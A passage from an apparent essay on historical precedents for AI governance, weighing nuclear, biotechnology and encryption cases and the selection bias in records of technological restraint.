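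Vermeer's own cases suggest that neither condition is enough. Embryo editing requires physical embryos and clinics that operate under strict laws, yet he counts the 2018 births from edited embryos as a failure of governance. He also credits the early success of encryption policy to agreement between the NSA and academics. That explanation is doubtful because the voluntary review scheme seems to have changed few papers.

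*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds a common theme in several other histories of technology: the people able to govern AI have little interest in doing so, while those who want to govern it lack the power. The nuclear physicists who wanted to prevent an arms race were in a similar position by 1945.

Comparisons with nuclear weapons are especially common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is software with thousands of peaceful uses, developed mainly by private companies. Hatz replies that many of the works do not depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear weapons. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some use the history to make ambitious proposals seem thinkable, and others use it as a warning.

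In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Rivals may react similarly when the leading AI company proposes that everyone slow down. The scholars Hatz reviews disagree about secrecy. Grace credits Szilard's campaign with limited or ambiguous success, while the philosopher Toby Ord stresses that spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. Ord concludes that the leading AI developer could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work.

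### Why the record may mislead

The comparison covers too few cases to establish which conditions matter. Seven conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, but the comparison includes only 22 norms and promises, several of them in the same field. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a young field is often small and has little money at stake. Many explanations would therefore fit the record.

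Historians also tend to study cases because of how they ended, such as scientists' compliance with the Asilomar guidelines or He Jiankui's violation of research norms. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, thinks this makes restraint look rarer than it is. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that technologies nobody built leave few traces, and that people later assume they would never have worked. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb. Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was also never built.

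The distortion could be large. If ten attempts at restraint succeeded and ten failed, but historians heard about only two of the successes and eight of the failures, restraint would seem to work 20 per cent of the time instead of the true 50 per cent.

Searching for forgotten cases of restraint can create the opposite error. People often abandon a technology because it works badly or costs too much, and counting such cases as restraint makes restraint look easier than it is. Maas has collected about 160 candidates and says many need much more analysis. His published examples include DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which had fallen well short of its goals by the time it ended, and the early electric car. He attributes the car's decline partly to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but weak batteries are a simpler explanation.

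Even a perfect historical record might be a poor guide to AI. Nobody would make money from a mirror bacterium for years, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it. The first nuclear reactor needed hundreds of tonnes of very pure graphite, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. AI also changes faster than people can study it, as Anthropic found with its long laboratory trial. Hatz suspects that the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

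AI Impacts raises the further difficulty that a single AI system might be able to cause a global disaster. A norm that stopped nine developers out of ten might then only delay the disaster until the tenth had finished. The danger from nuclear power, by contrast, grows roughly with the number of plants, so a norm that prevents half of them prevents about half of the danger.
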